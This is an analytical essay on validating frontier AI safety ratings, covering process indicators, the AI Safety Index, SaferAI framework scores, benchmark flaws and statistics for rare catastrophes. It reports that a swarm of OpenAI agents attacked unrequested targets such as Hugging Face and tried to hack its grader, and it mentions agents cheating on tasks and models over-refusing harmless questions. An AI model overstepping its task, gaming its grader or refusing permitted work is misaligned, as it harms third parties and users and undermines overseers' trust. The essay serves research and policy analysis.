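# Process Indicators and Outcome Validation in Frontier AI Safety Ratings

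## Why AI safety ratings score practices, and what validating them would mean

AI safety ratings are grades or scores that outside organisations give to frontier AI developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable available. A grade expresses how well a developer manages the risk of serious harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or AI agents breaking into computer systems with nobody able to stop them. One example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Raters work mostly from what companies do and disclose, including whether a developer has a safety framework (a published policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks), whether outsiders test its models, and how it protects them from theft. They cannot score developers on catastrophes, because no AI developer has yet caused one.

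That may be good enough for a reader who wants to compare companies, but it is much less satisfactory when money or legal permission depends on the grade. Suppose an insurer covers a loss of $1 billion and believes that a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it in a given year. Leaving out expenses and profit, the fair yearly premium is the chance times the loss, or $1 million. If the insurer gives top-rated developers a 20% discount, it is assuming that their chance is only 1 in 1,250. Checking that assumption against events would take many thousands of company-years (one company observed for one year), and the few frontier developers add only a few each year. A regulator that gives well-rated developers faster approval makes the same kind of assumption, usually without writing down a number.

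### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea dates from July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a counterpart to FINRA, which is funded by US brokerage firms and regulates them under federal supervision. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the new body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

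李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the fullest account of the authority's planned work, summarising The Information's reporting for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The authority would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group has not settled whether the authority should run tests itself, since a unit of the US Commerce Department already does some. Membership is also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay out of the first round, though the authority's thresholds could bring them in later. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, pointed out that nobody has set out the authority's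 enforcement powers.

The three companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled along with a draft executive order that, according to 李, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed. The government instead offered a one-page pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Basu (2026) described it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as a formal turn to self-regulation. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

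These are all commitments about process. The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent, so two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very unequal rigour. Desai (2026) raised this objection in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and has an interest in stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. A rating that gives a point for having an outside audit would give it to both developers.

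Assessments of this kind may soon decide who can sell a model. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency with power to block releases, Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum that certifies companies and uses market access as leverage, and Hassabis wants a standards body whose voluntary reviews could become mandatory. Three policy researchers explained in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that, under the Hassabis proposal, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and taking part would become a condition of US deployment once the process had proven itself. Somebody will have to decide what counts as proof, and the researchers doubted that the means exist yet. They wrote that frontier assessment has no settled science and that nobody reports the uncertainty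 in its results.

The companies have since made more proposals. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) offered a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

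### The nuclear precedent

US nuclear power is the closest precedent for tying money to such a score. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities that run the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and specialists from other utilities to each plant. The team watches operators at work and reviews maintenance and training, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The utilities' chief executives see the grades, but the public does not. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, describes embarrassment in front of peers as one of INPO's strongest tools.

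The same utilities own their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to plants and income lost while a plant is idle. NEIL underwrites essentially all the property insurance of US nuclear utilities, according to AM Best, which rates insurers. It has considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a plant with a good grade pays less. The grade is only one input, since NEIL also has a panel of nuclear engineers for its own loss prevention work, according to a 2025 AM Best release on Business Wire.

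Outsiders can't easily tell how much a better grade saves a plant. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL)'s *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2001) for the South Texas Project plant gives the year's premium as a single sum, $1,323,600. The link between grades and premiums is therefore much better established than its strength, and the discount might be small, which matters to anyone citing NEIL as a model for AI insurance.

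The policy does show why members would care about one another's grades. On top of the premium, it sets a "retrospective premium adjustment" of $6,618,000, five times the premium, which the insurer can demand from the plant when losses run high. By 2025 NEIL could charge each member ten times its annual premium. A careless plant can therefore cost all the others money, so every member has a reason to want honest grading. AI developers share no such pool, and nothing in the reported plan for the Standards Authority would create one.

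The precedent is weak evidence that process grades forecast catastrophe. No US power reactor has melted down since INPO began. NEIL has never used its right to the extra premium, and AM Best uses stress tests to judge whether the insurer could survive two maximum losses, because such losses have never occurred. The premium also covers losses such as broken turbines and idle months, not harm to the public, so a grade could forecast the insured losses very well and still miss a rare release of radiation that hurts people.

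### From a written plan to harm done

Medicine faced the same difficulty long before. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966), Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied the quality of health care, sorted the evidence about it into structure, process and outcome. Structure includes a hospital's equipment, its qualified staff and how it organises them. Process is what the staff do for patients, such as taking a proper history or choosing the right drug. Outcome is what happens to the patients. Donabedian warned that outcomes are hard to use as a test of care because patients recover or die for many other reasons, and some outcomes take years to appear. Process is quicker to observe and closer to what a doctor controls. In a 1988 paper, he added that structure and process should be used to judge quality only after someone has shown that good structure makes good process more likely,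 and that good process makes good outcomes more likely.

The scheme carries over to AI with one extra step, an intermediate outcome between process and outcome. Suppose a thief with a stolen password enters the network where a developer keeps the weights of its best model, the numbers needed to run a copy. The developer has a written incident-response plan that names who cuts off access and whom they call first. The plan is a process indicator, a measure of what an organisation does to stay safe. In Donabedian's scheme the document counts as structure and a rehearsal of it as process, but the term "process indicator" covers both. The number of hours before staff notice the thief is an intermediate outcome, a measurable result short of catastrophe. The outcome is the harm that follows if the thief gets away with the weights and uses the model to attack, say, a hospital network, or the harm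 that the developer avoids by stopping the theft.

Success or failure at one step doesn't guarantee the same at the next. The plan may list the phone number of someone who left last year. Staff may notice the thief within nine hours, which is fast, but still be too late because copying the file took two. And a badly run developer may have its weights stolen but be lucky that the thief does little with them.

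Data also gets scarcer as the measures get closer to what people care about. A rater can quickly check whether each developer has a plan. Detection times exist only for intrusions that developers have noticed, so a company with poor monitoring can honestly report a short average. Staged break-ins avoid this problem because the testers know when each one began. There is no data yet on catastrophic harm.

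### Three kinds of validity

Validation means checking whether a score measures or predicts what its makers claim. Psychologists developed much of its vocabulary in the 1950s for tests of ability and personality.

Content validity is whether a score covers the right things in sensible proportions. Experts judge it by comparing the rated items with the ways things could go wrong. A rating that gave points for an incident-response plan but none for monitoring would fail, because nobody can respond to a break-in they have not detected. Desai's warning about audits with a narrow scope concerns content validity, since customers may take a favourable report on a few controls as an endorsement of the whole system. Part of the dispute over the Standards Authority does too, because whoever writes the rules also decides which risks count. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused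 the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and said that the dispute was over who writes the rules. Content validity is the easiest kind to establish, but a panel of experts can agree on a list and all be wrong about what prevents accidents.

A score has concurrent validity if it agrees with another measure of the same thing taken at about the same time. For example, one could compare developers' scores for incident response with their detection times in staged break-ins that month, or compare a public rating with the findings of people who have inside access. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. Agreement with such findings would be evidence that a rating is valid. Two ratings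 based on the same published policies provide very little evidence when they agree, because both would overrate a company whose practices fall short of its policies.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score given now forecasts later outcomes, as a university might check whether entrance marks forecast degree results. The insurer's discount and the regulator's fast approval both depend on this kind of validity, and a rating can have the other two kinds without it. Predictive validity is unusually hard to establish for frontier AI, even apart from the absence of catastrophes. The Council on Foreign Relations article pointed out that certification at a single moment fails for systems that change between measurements, and a developer that earned its grade in January may be running quite different models by December. Once a premium depends on a measure, companies also work to improve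 their result on that measure (Goodhart's law), and a score that used to forecast outcomes may stop doing so.

### The two links

With no catastrophes to count, the natural substitute is to count smaller incidents, including near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. This validates a rating only if developers with better practices have fewer or milder small incidents, and developers with fewer small incidents are less likely to have a catastrophe. In the running example, a developer with a good plan would have to catch intruders sooner, and catching ordinary intruders sooner would have to make the one truly dangerous theft less likely to succeed.

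It is tempting to think that two fairly good links make a fairly good chain. They need not. Let *a* be the correlation between a developer's safety score and its freedom from small events, and *b* the correlation between freedom from small events and freedom from catastrophe. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) The correlation between the score and freedom from catastrophe can then lie anywhere in the range

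*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

If both links are 0.6, which would be a respectable finding, the range runs from −0.28 to 1, so better-rated developers could be somewhat more prone to catastrophe even though both links hold. The sign is certain only when *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1, so two equal links must each exceed about 0.71. If practices affect catastrophes only through small events, the correlation in the simple linear case is the product of the two links, 0.36, which is positive but weak. Whether that assumption holds depends on how accidents happen and cannot be settled with more data on the first link.

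In medicine, a treatment can improve an intermediate outcome and still kill patients through another effect. Irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, and some drugs suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, against placebo in patients whose extra beats the drugs had been shown to reduce. In results from 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

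Arguments about AI incidents often rest on the second link without testing it. Amodei's September essay centers on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and tried to hack the program that graded them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and worried that within 6 to 12 months one might take over the entire internet. This argument about mechanism is plausible and gives a reason to take the incident seriously, but it does not show that developers with more such incidents are more likely to have a catastrophe, which is the evidence a rating would need.

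Amodei also wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The useful figure for the first link is therefore how often they happen at each developer, but current counts partly reflect how hard each company looks and how much it discloses. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called in September for common measurements and incident reporting protocols, and the Standards Authority's reporting rules could serve the same purpose. Better counts would help only with the first link. Testing the second requires a field with enough small events and catastrophes to compare, which for now means looking outside AI.

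## What current AI safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that equals or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and published the grades in July. They relied mainly on public material, such as policies, research papers, news reports and the system cards in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. They also sent every company a 35-question survey, and five companies answered it.

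Seven outside experts reviewed evidence sheets on each company and gave it a letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise. Grades range from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). Indicators have no fixed weights within a domain, so a single scandal may determine one reviewer's grade and barely affect another's. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

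The table gives the results and, for comparison, overall scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The benchmarks the reviewers saw include HELM Safety.

| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Current Harms grade, July 2026 | HELM Safety (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.67 | B- | 0.96 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.31 | C | 0.97 |
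| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.08 | C | 0.87 |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.10 | D- | not available |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | 1.12 | C- | 0.81 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | 0.98 | C- | 0.98 |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 1.17 | F | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | 1.02 | D- | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | not rated | F | 0.67 |

The letters can make small differences look large. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, and a C+ starts at 2.3. (The text of the July edition still gives OpenAI a C+, while its table has a C.)

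### Sorting the 37 indicators

The institute groups its indicators by topic. For validation, it is more useful to sort them by whether they record what a company does, what it discloses, what it promises or believes, or what happened as a result. The rough breakdown below is based on the published definitions.

| Kind of fact | Number | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 14 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; trials of how much a model helps people do harm; independent review of safety tests; outside testing before release; rewards for finding flaws; protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training by users); watermarking; user privacy; military use; internal monitoring and control; safety research; support for outside research; company structure; whistleblowing record |
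| Disclosure | 7 | How testers drew out a model's full abilities; openness of the whistleblowing policy; system prompts (a model's standing instructions); specifications of intended behaviour; reporting to the G7; answering the institute's survey; reporting incidents to governments |
| Stated position | 11 | Four on the text of the safety framework; existential safety strategy; quality of the whistleblowing policy; signing the EU code of practice; the 2024 Seoul safety commitments; endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now; leaders' statements about extreme risks; engagement with regulation |
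| Outcome, on the institute's reading | 5 | Four sets of benchmarks; major safety incidents and the company's response |

A few of these indicators could go in another row. Engagement with regulation includes lobbying, which is conduct as well as opinion, and the indicator on incident reporting covers both promises and track record. But no reasonable reclassification would add many indicators to the last row.

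Only one of the nine indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Current Harms domain measures harm in the world, although the institute describes the domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". That indicator covers major safety incidents. Four others are benchmark results, which record how a model answers test questions, and the other four concern company decisions about fine-tuning, watermarks, privacy settings and military work.

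That indicator mixes different kinds of information. OpenAI's entry includes lawsuits over deaths alongside the company's own account of its incident-response plans, with their escalation thresholds and on-call rotas. Mistral's entry describes an incident in which the company was the victim of hackers who stole its source code. The entries describe cases without giving a rate per user or per year, and a company with a hundred times as many users as another will have more cases to describe.

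### How far an outcome can move the grade

The overall score is an average of six domains, so raising a company's grade in one domain from C to B adds about 0.17 to its overall score. The gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind is 0.27. If a reviewer weighted the nine Current Harms indicators equally, the incident record would make up 1/9 of that domain's 1/6 share, or a little under 2% of the overall score. Raising a company's incident record from F to A would then add 0.07 to its score.

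Reviewers don't have to weight the indicators equally, and the grades suggest that they used this discretion to take real harm into account. xAI's model scored the same as Google's on HELM Safety and better on some other tests, yet xAI got an F for Current Harms and Google DeepMind got a C. Reviewers cited the use of xAI's Grok to mass-produce sexualised images, some of them of children. With a C for Current Harms, xAI would have had an overall score between 0.87 and 0.98, a D-, and would have ranked about fifth instead of seventh.

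Averaging still limits how much the Current Harms grade can affect the overall score. Anthropic's B- in that domain is worth less than 3 points, so replacing it with a zero would lower Anthropic's overall score by less than 0.5, leaving it with at least 2.16 and still ahead of Google DeepMind. A developer could therefore get zero in the only domain that is supposed to be about outcomes and still come third of nine. This may be defensible in a rating meant to encourage good practice in general, but an insurer would want to know about it.

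The institute acknowledges several other limits. It cannot verify companies' individual claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. It warns that by focusing on what can be documented, it may undervalue safety culture. And because companies control what they disclose, a low grade can result from either poor practice or a lack of disclosure.

The most serious gap concerns the theft of model weights. Companies rarely reveal what they spend on protecting their weights, so the institute looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks their models pose. A developer can test very thoroughly whether its model helps hackers and still have a network that hackers can easily enter. The index fails on content validity here because it doesn't directly measure the defence that matters most in the example of the thief with a stolen password.

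### Are benchmark scores outcomes?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The scores are test results rather than developers' promises, and outsiders can produce them without the developer's help. They count as intermediate outcomes if better scores are associated with less harm. There is little evidence on whether they are, and the scores supplied to the index's reviewers give some reasons for doubt.

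Alibaba Cloud's model came first on HELM Safety, with 0.98, and Z.ai's came first, with 0.94, on AIR-Bench, which measures the share of policy-violating requests that a model refuses. Both companies got a D- overall. Z.ai's model may have come first partly because it refuses too much. It scored only 0.46 on XSTest, a part of HELM Safety that checks whether models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

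XSTest is no longer informative for most other developers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks the test as saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that it barely separates them. Six of the eight models in the index with a result score 0.90 or more. Mistral, which ranks last in the index, ties on XSTest with Anthropic, which ranks first.

Small processing choices can also change a company's average substantially. Google's model scored 0.00 on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias with three options per question. Guessing would score about a third, so the scoring program probably couldn't read the format of the answers. Google's average of 0.87 excludes this test and would be 0.70 with it. Mistral's model scored 0.14 on the same test, which is also worse than guessing, but Mistral's average includes that result. Without it, the average would rise from 0.67 to 0.81,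 equal to Z.ai's. On AIR-Bench, Google's printed average of 0.77 is lower than all four of the category scores behind it, which is impossible for an average. Meta's newest model has no results on any of the four benchmark sets, so Meta's Current Harms grade must rest on the other five indicators.

Averages over different kinds of behaviour are hard to interpret. The index also uses a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains that the dashboard averages six tests of risky behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One test measures whether models refuse hazardous expert questions about viruses, and another measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy on academic exam questions. The average gives both tests equal weight, although only the virus test has much to do with pandemics. Google's model scored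 99.5 on the virus test, nearly the worst possible result, but its overall average of 57.7 doesn't show this.

These weaknesses are common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks defined in advance. Pass or fail rates are the main or only measure in 79%, and 68% consist of isolated single exchanges, although many people use AI in long conversations or for tasks with many steps. Severity is the most important thing to include in a rating concerned with catastrophe, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

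A better score on one quality can also hide a loss in another. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) noted that gains in safety sometimes reduce accuracy, and that standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist. Benchmarks are useful for finding faults in a model, and a very low score is a good reason to worry. The Future of Life Institute itself advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a floor. But a high score is weak evidence that a developer causes little harm, and calling it a demonstrated outcome is an overstatement.

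### SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates a much narrower thing in much more detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by SaferAI researchers and others, which adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking. They fall under four headings with equal weight:

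- risk identification, including risks that nobody has listed yet
- risk analysis and evaluation, including how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would trigger action
- risk treatment, such as protecting the weights and preventing misuse
- risk governance, which covers who decides, who checks them and what they disclose

Scorers gave each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider"). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which gives an earlier set of scores with the same structure, includes a criterion for whether the company has defined escalation procedures for incidents. This criterion makes up a quarter of the decision-making part, which is a quarter of risk governance, which is a quarter of the total, so it contributes about 1.6% of the total. Anthropic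 and xAI each got 75% on it, OpenAI 50%, Meta 10% and Google DeepMind 0%. The 0% means that scorers found no such procedure in the evidence they were scoring, though Google DeepMind's staff may still know whom to contact in an incident.

Overall scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, the median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would get 54%, so most companies could raise their scores substantially by adopting what is already in other companies' frameworks. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on committing to look for kinds of risk they hadn't already identified. The scores are for the 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose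 this, but a formal rating system would need a rule about such connections.

Stelling and colleagues carefully documented what companies have promised. They published the passages and reasoning behind every score, so anyone can check whether they read a framework correctly. But readers cannot tell from a framework's text whether the company does what it wrote. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Scores can also be too low, since a developer with excellent internal procedures but a short public document would score poorly.

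Even if companies keep every promise, the criteria reward having a process without testing whether the process is any good. A developer can score well for committing to stop when a model reaches a certain threshold, even if the threshold is so high that the model becomes dangerous first. Stelling and colleagues point this out and, like Desai, worry about weak outside audits. They also say that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell honest commitments from empty ones. The proposed AI Assurance Levels would address this gap by grading how thoroughly an auditor has checked.

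The researchers write in their results that closing the gap between typical and best practice could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". This crucial assumption is reasonable, since the criteria draw on practices in industries with good safety records. But those industries also had inspectors, accident investigations and decades of operating experience, so it is hard to say how much of their safety came from having the right documents.

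### What a refusal score shows about a company

An alternative to reading documents is to test the models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched an index that does this on 1 December (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on the same subject. It includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise rank first. The score is an average of the two rates that gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests.

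It uses four public tests and one of the firm's own, which applies common tricks for getting around a refusal. The testers reach commercial models through the developers' own services. To imitate a motivated attacker, they run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on local machines without added safety filters. The requests concern harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Bias, manipulation and data privacy are left for later versions because the right answer depends on judgment or context.

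One big advantage of a refusal score over the other two ratings is that testers don't have to take the developer's word. If a company says its model won't help with chemical weapons, a tester can check by asking the model for that help. For commercial models, the result is also evidence about the company, since the company trained the model to refuse and perhaps added filters.

Refusal tests don't measure most of the 37 indicators, however. A model can refuse every request in the test while its developer leaves the weights poorly protected, ignores staff who raise concerns, or internally uses a version with the refusals removed. Refusals also offer little protection once a model's weights are public. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their frontier models without safeguards that resist tampering. Z.ai's model has an excellent refusal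 rate on AIR-Bench, but its users are free to retrain it.

Models can also cause harm when nobody has made a harmful request. Artificial Analysis introduces its index by mentioning recent incidents in which models persistently pursued a goal and caused harmful side effects. When OpenAI's swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face, nobody had asked it to, so there was no request to refuse. Artificial Analysis plans to cover malicious tool calls (harmful actions that an agent takes through other software) in future versions of the index. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, already comes closer to measuring unrequested harm, since one of its tests measures how often agents cheat while doing ordinary tasks. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. But like Artificial Analysis, it publishes separate results for each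 model, even though a developer's models all share one security team.

Finally, the amount of harm depends on how many people use a model and what they ask. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of the harmful kind.

In their figures for an older Anthropic model, the refusal rates for self-harm and hate speech look similar, at 97.8% and 95.1%. Hate speech was more common in real conversations, at 1.4 queries per thousand against 0.5 for self-harm. The formula gives one harmful answer in about 91,000 queries for self-harm and one in about 15,000 for hate speech, about six times the rate.

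The difference between companies can be larger still. The same researchers simulated conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts, and found that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. After estimating how many such conversations take place and how inadequate the responses were, they put the potential harm from OpenAI's model at about 14 times that from Anthropic's, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These are rough estimates of exposure, and the researchers did not observe any injuries. Still, the estimates illustrate why an insurer could justifiably charge two developers with the same failure rate very different premiums.

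### Do the ratings agree?

Safety ratings mostly agree on the broad order of companies. Anthropic and OpenAI lead both SaferAI's scores and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and xAI is last among the five companies that appear in both. The ratings agree less about the middle. Stelling and colleagues put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, an independent rating by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this difference to scope, since AI Lab Watch also counts factors such as research and model cards. Scope explains less of the disagreement with the AI Safety Index, because its four framework indicators follow SaferAI's structure. The index's December 2025 edition gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for safety frameworks specifically.

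Across the eight companies with a HELM Safety result, that result correlates only moderately with the index's overall score, with a rank correlation of about 0.66. With so few companies, the true correlation could be anywhere from near zero to nearly perfect. The two scores also aren't independent, because the reviewers had access to the benchmark results.

Neither the AI Safety Index nor SaferAI's study gives a figure for how closely its reviewers agreed. The institute that publishes the Index keeps individual grades confidential. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four headings and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed everything, and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements were left. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it does not produce two independent sets of scores to compare.

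Some disagreement among reviewers is still visible in the July 2026 edition of the index. Several found little to evaluate about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. DeepSeek's overall score rose from 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) to 1.02 that December, then fell to 0.47 the following July. Over that year the panel went from six members to eight and then seven, and the institute added indicators. Without the individual grades, readers can't tell whether DeepSeek improved and then got worse or the reviewers changed their minds about how to treat a company that discloses very little.

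Publishing the spread of grades would help a lot, even without naming the reviewers. Suppose that five reviewers grade each domain and that their grades for the same company typically differ from the average by two-thirds of a point. The standard error of a domain score is then 0.67/√5, or about 0.3, and that of the overall score is 0.3/√6, or about 0.12, if the errors in different domains are independent. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's fall of 0.03 and the difference of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be well within the noise, but xAI's fall of 0.52 would not. The real spread could be larger or smaller.

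Agreement of this kind shows reliability, meaning that repeating a measurement gives much the same result. A rating must be reliable to be valid, because the correlation between a score and any outcome cannot, apart from chance, exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If reliability is 0.64, where 1 means no random error, the score would correlate with even a perfect record of future accidents at no more than 0.8.

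A score can be perfectly reliable, meaning that reviewers agree on it, and still have no value as a forecast. For example, all seven reviewers could give a B to an incident-response plan that lists an outdated phone number. Adding reviewers would not correct the score, because they would all rely on the same faulty evidence. Someone would have to call the number to learn whether the plan works.

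## Statistical theory: what can be learned when no catastrophe has happened

A record without catastrophes contains some information about risk, and the rule of three gives a quick measure of how much. Let *p* be the chance that a company causes a catastrophe in a given year. Assume for now that *p* is the same for every company and every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through *n* company-years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

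(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, if the report covers more than 30 patients.

Nine AI companies observed for four years make 36 company-years, so the bound is 3/36, or about 8% a year. If each company had that much risk, a catastrophe somewhere in the industry would be slightly more likely than not in any given year. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or about 333 years for nine companies.

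An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. An insurer who covered a $1 billion loss and priced it at the 8% bound would charge $80 million a year, and nobody would buy the policy. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warned that bounds chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommended using all the available information candidly instead. Upper bounds are even worse for comparing groups, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* pointed out. If the nine companies are split into five with bad ratings and four with good ones, the bound after four years without a catastrophe is about 14% for the badly rated group and 17% for the well-rated group. The well-rated group looks more dangerous only because it has fewer companies.

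The bound also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines a safety system for a nuclear plant and finds that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because faulty software may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. AI developers use similar training methods, so one hidden flaw could be present at all nine companies. In the extreme case, nine companies with the same flaw provide only as much evidence as one. Four years without a catastrophe at one company give an upper bound of 53% on the annual probability of catastrophe (from the exact formula, since the rule of three is inaccurate for so few years).

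### Testing a rating against catastrophes

Now suppose that a rating is right, and by a wide margin. The five badly rated companies each have a yearly risk of 1 in 100, and the four well-rated ones 1 in 1,000. Over ten years, the chance that nothing happens at any of them is

0.99⁵⁰ × 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.58.

The table compares this with a world in which the rating is worthless and all nine companies have a yearly risk of 0.6%. The expected number of catastrophes for the industry is the same in both cases.

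| Record after ten years | Chance if the rating is right | Chance if the rating is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 58% | 58% |
| One, at a badly rated company | 29% | 18% |
| One, at a well-rated company | 2% | 14% |
| Two or more | 10% | 10% |

The most likely record is one with no catastrophe, and it is equally likely whether the rating predicts risk or is worthless, so it is no evidence about the rating. A catastrophe at a badly rated company would be weak support for the rating, because more than half the companies are badly rated and one of them could easily be hit even if the rating were worthless. A catastrophe at a well-rated company would be stronger evidence, against the rating, because it is about six times as likely if the rating is worthless as it is if the rating predicts risk.

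Showing that the rating predicts catastrophes, at the usual 5% standard of significance, would require at least six catastrophes, all at badly rated companies. If the rating did not predict catastrophes, each one would have a 5 in 9 chance of happening at a badly rated company, so five in a row would do so by luck 5.3% of the time and six in a row 2.9% of the time. At the assumed rates, six catastrophes would take about 110 years, which is longer than any regulator could wait.

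This example is generous, because it assumes a tenfold difference in risk. The insurer who gives top-rated developers a 20% discount is assuming a difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,250. A standard approximation for the number of company-years needed in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, is

7.85 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)².

For the discount, this comes to about 350,000 company-years in each group. The discount may be fair, but catastrophe data will never show it.

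### Why old years count for less

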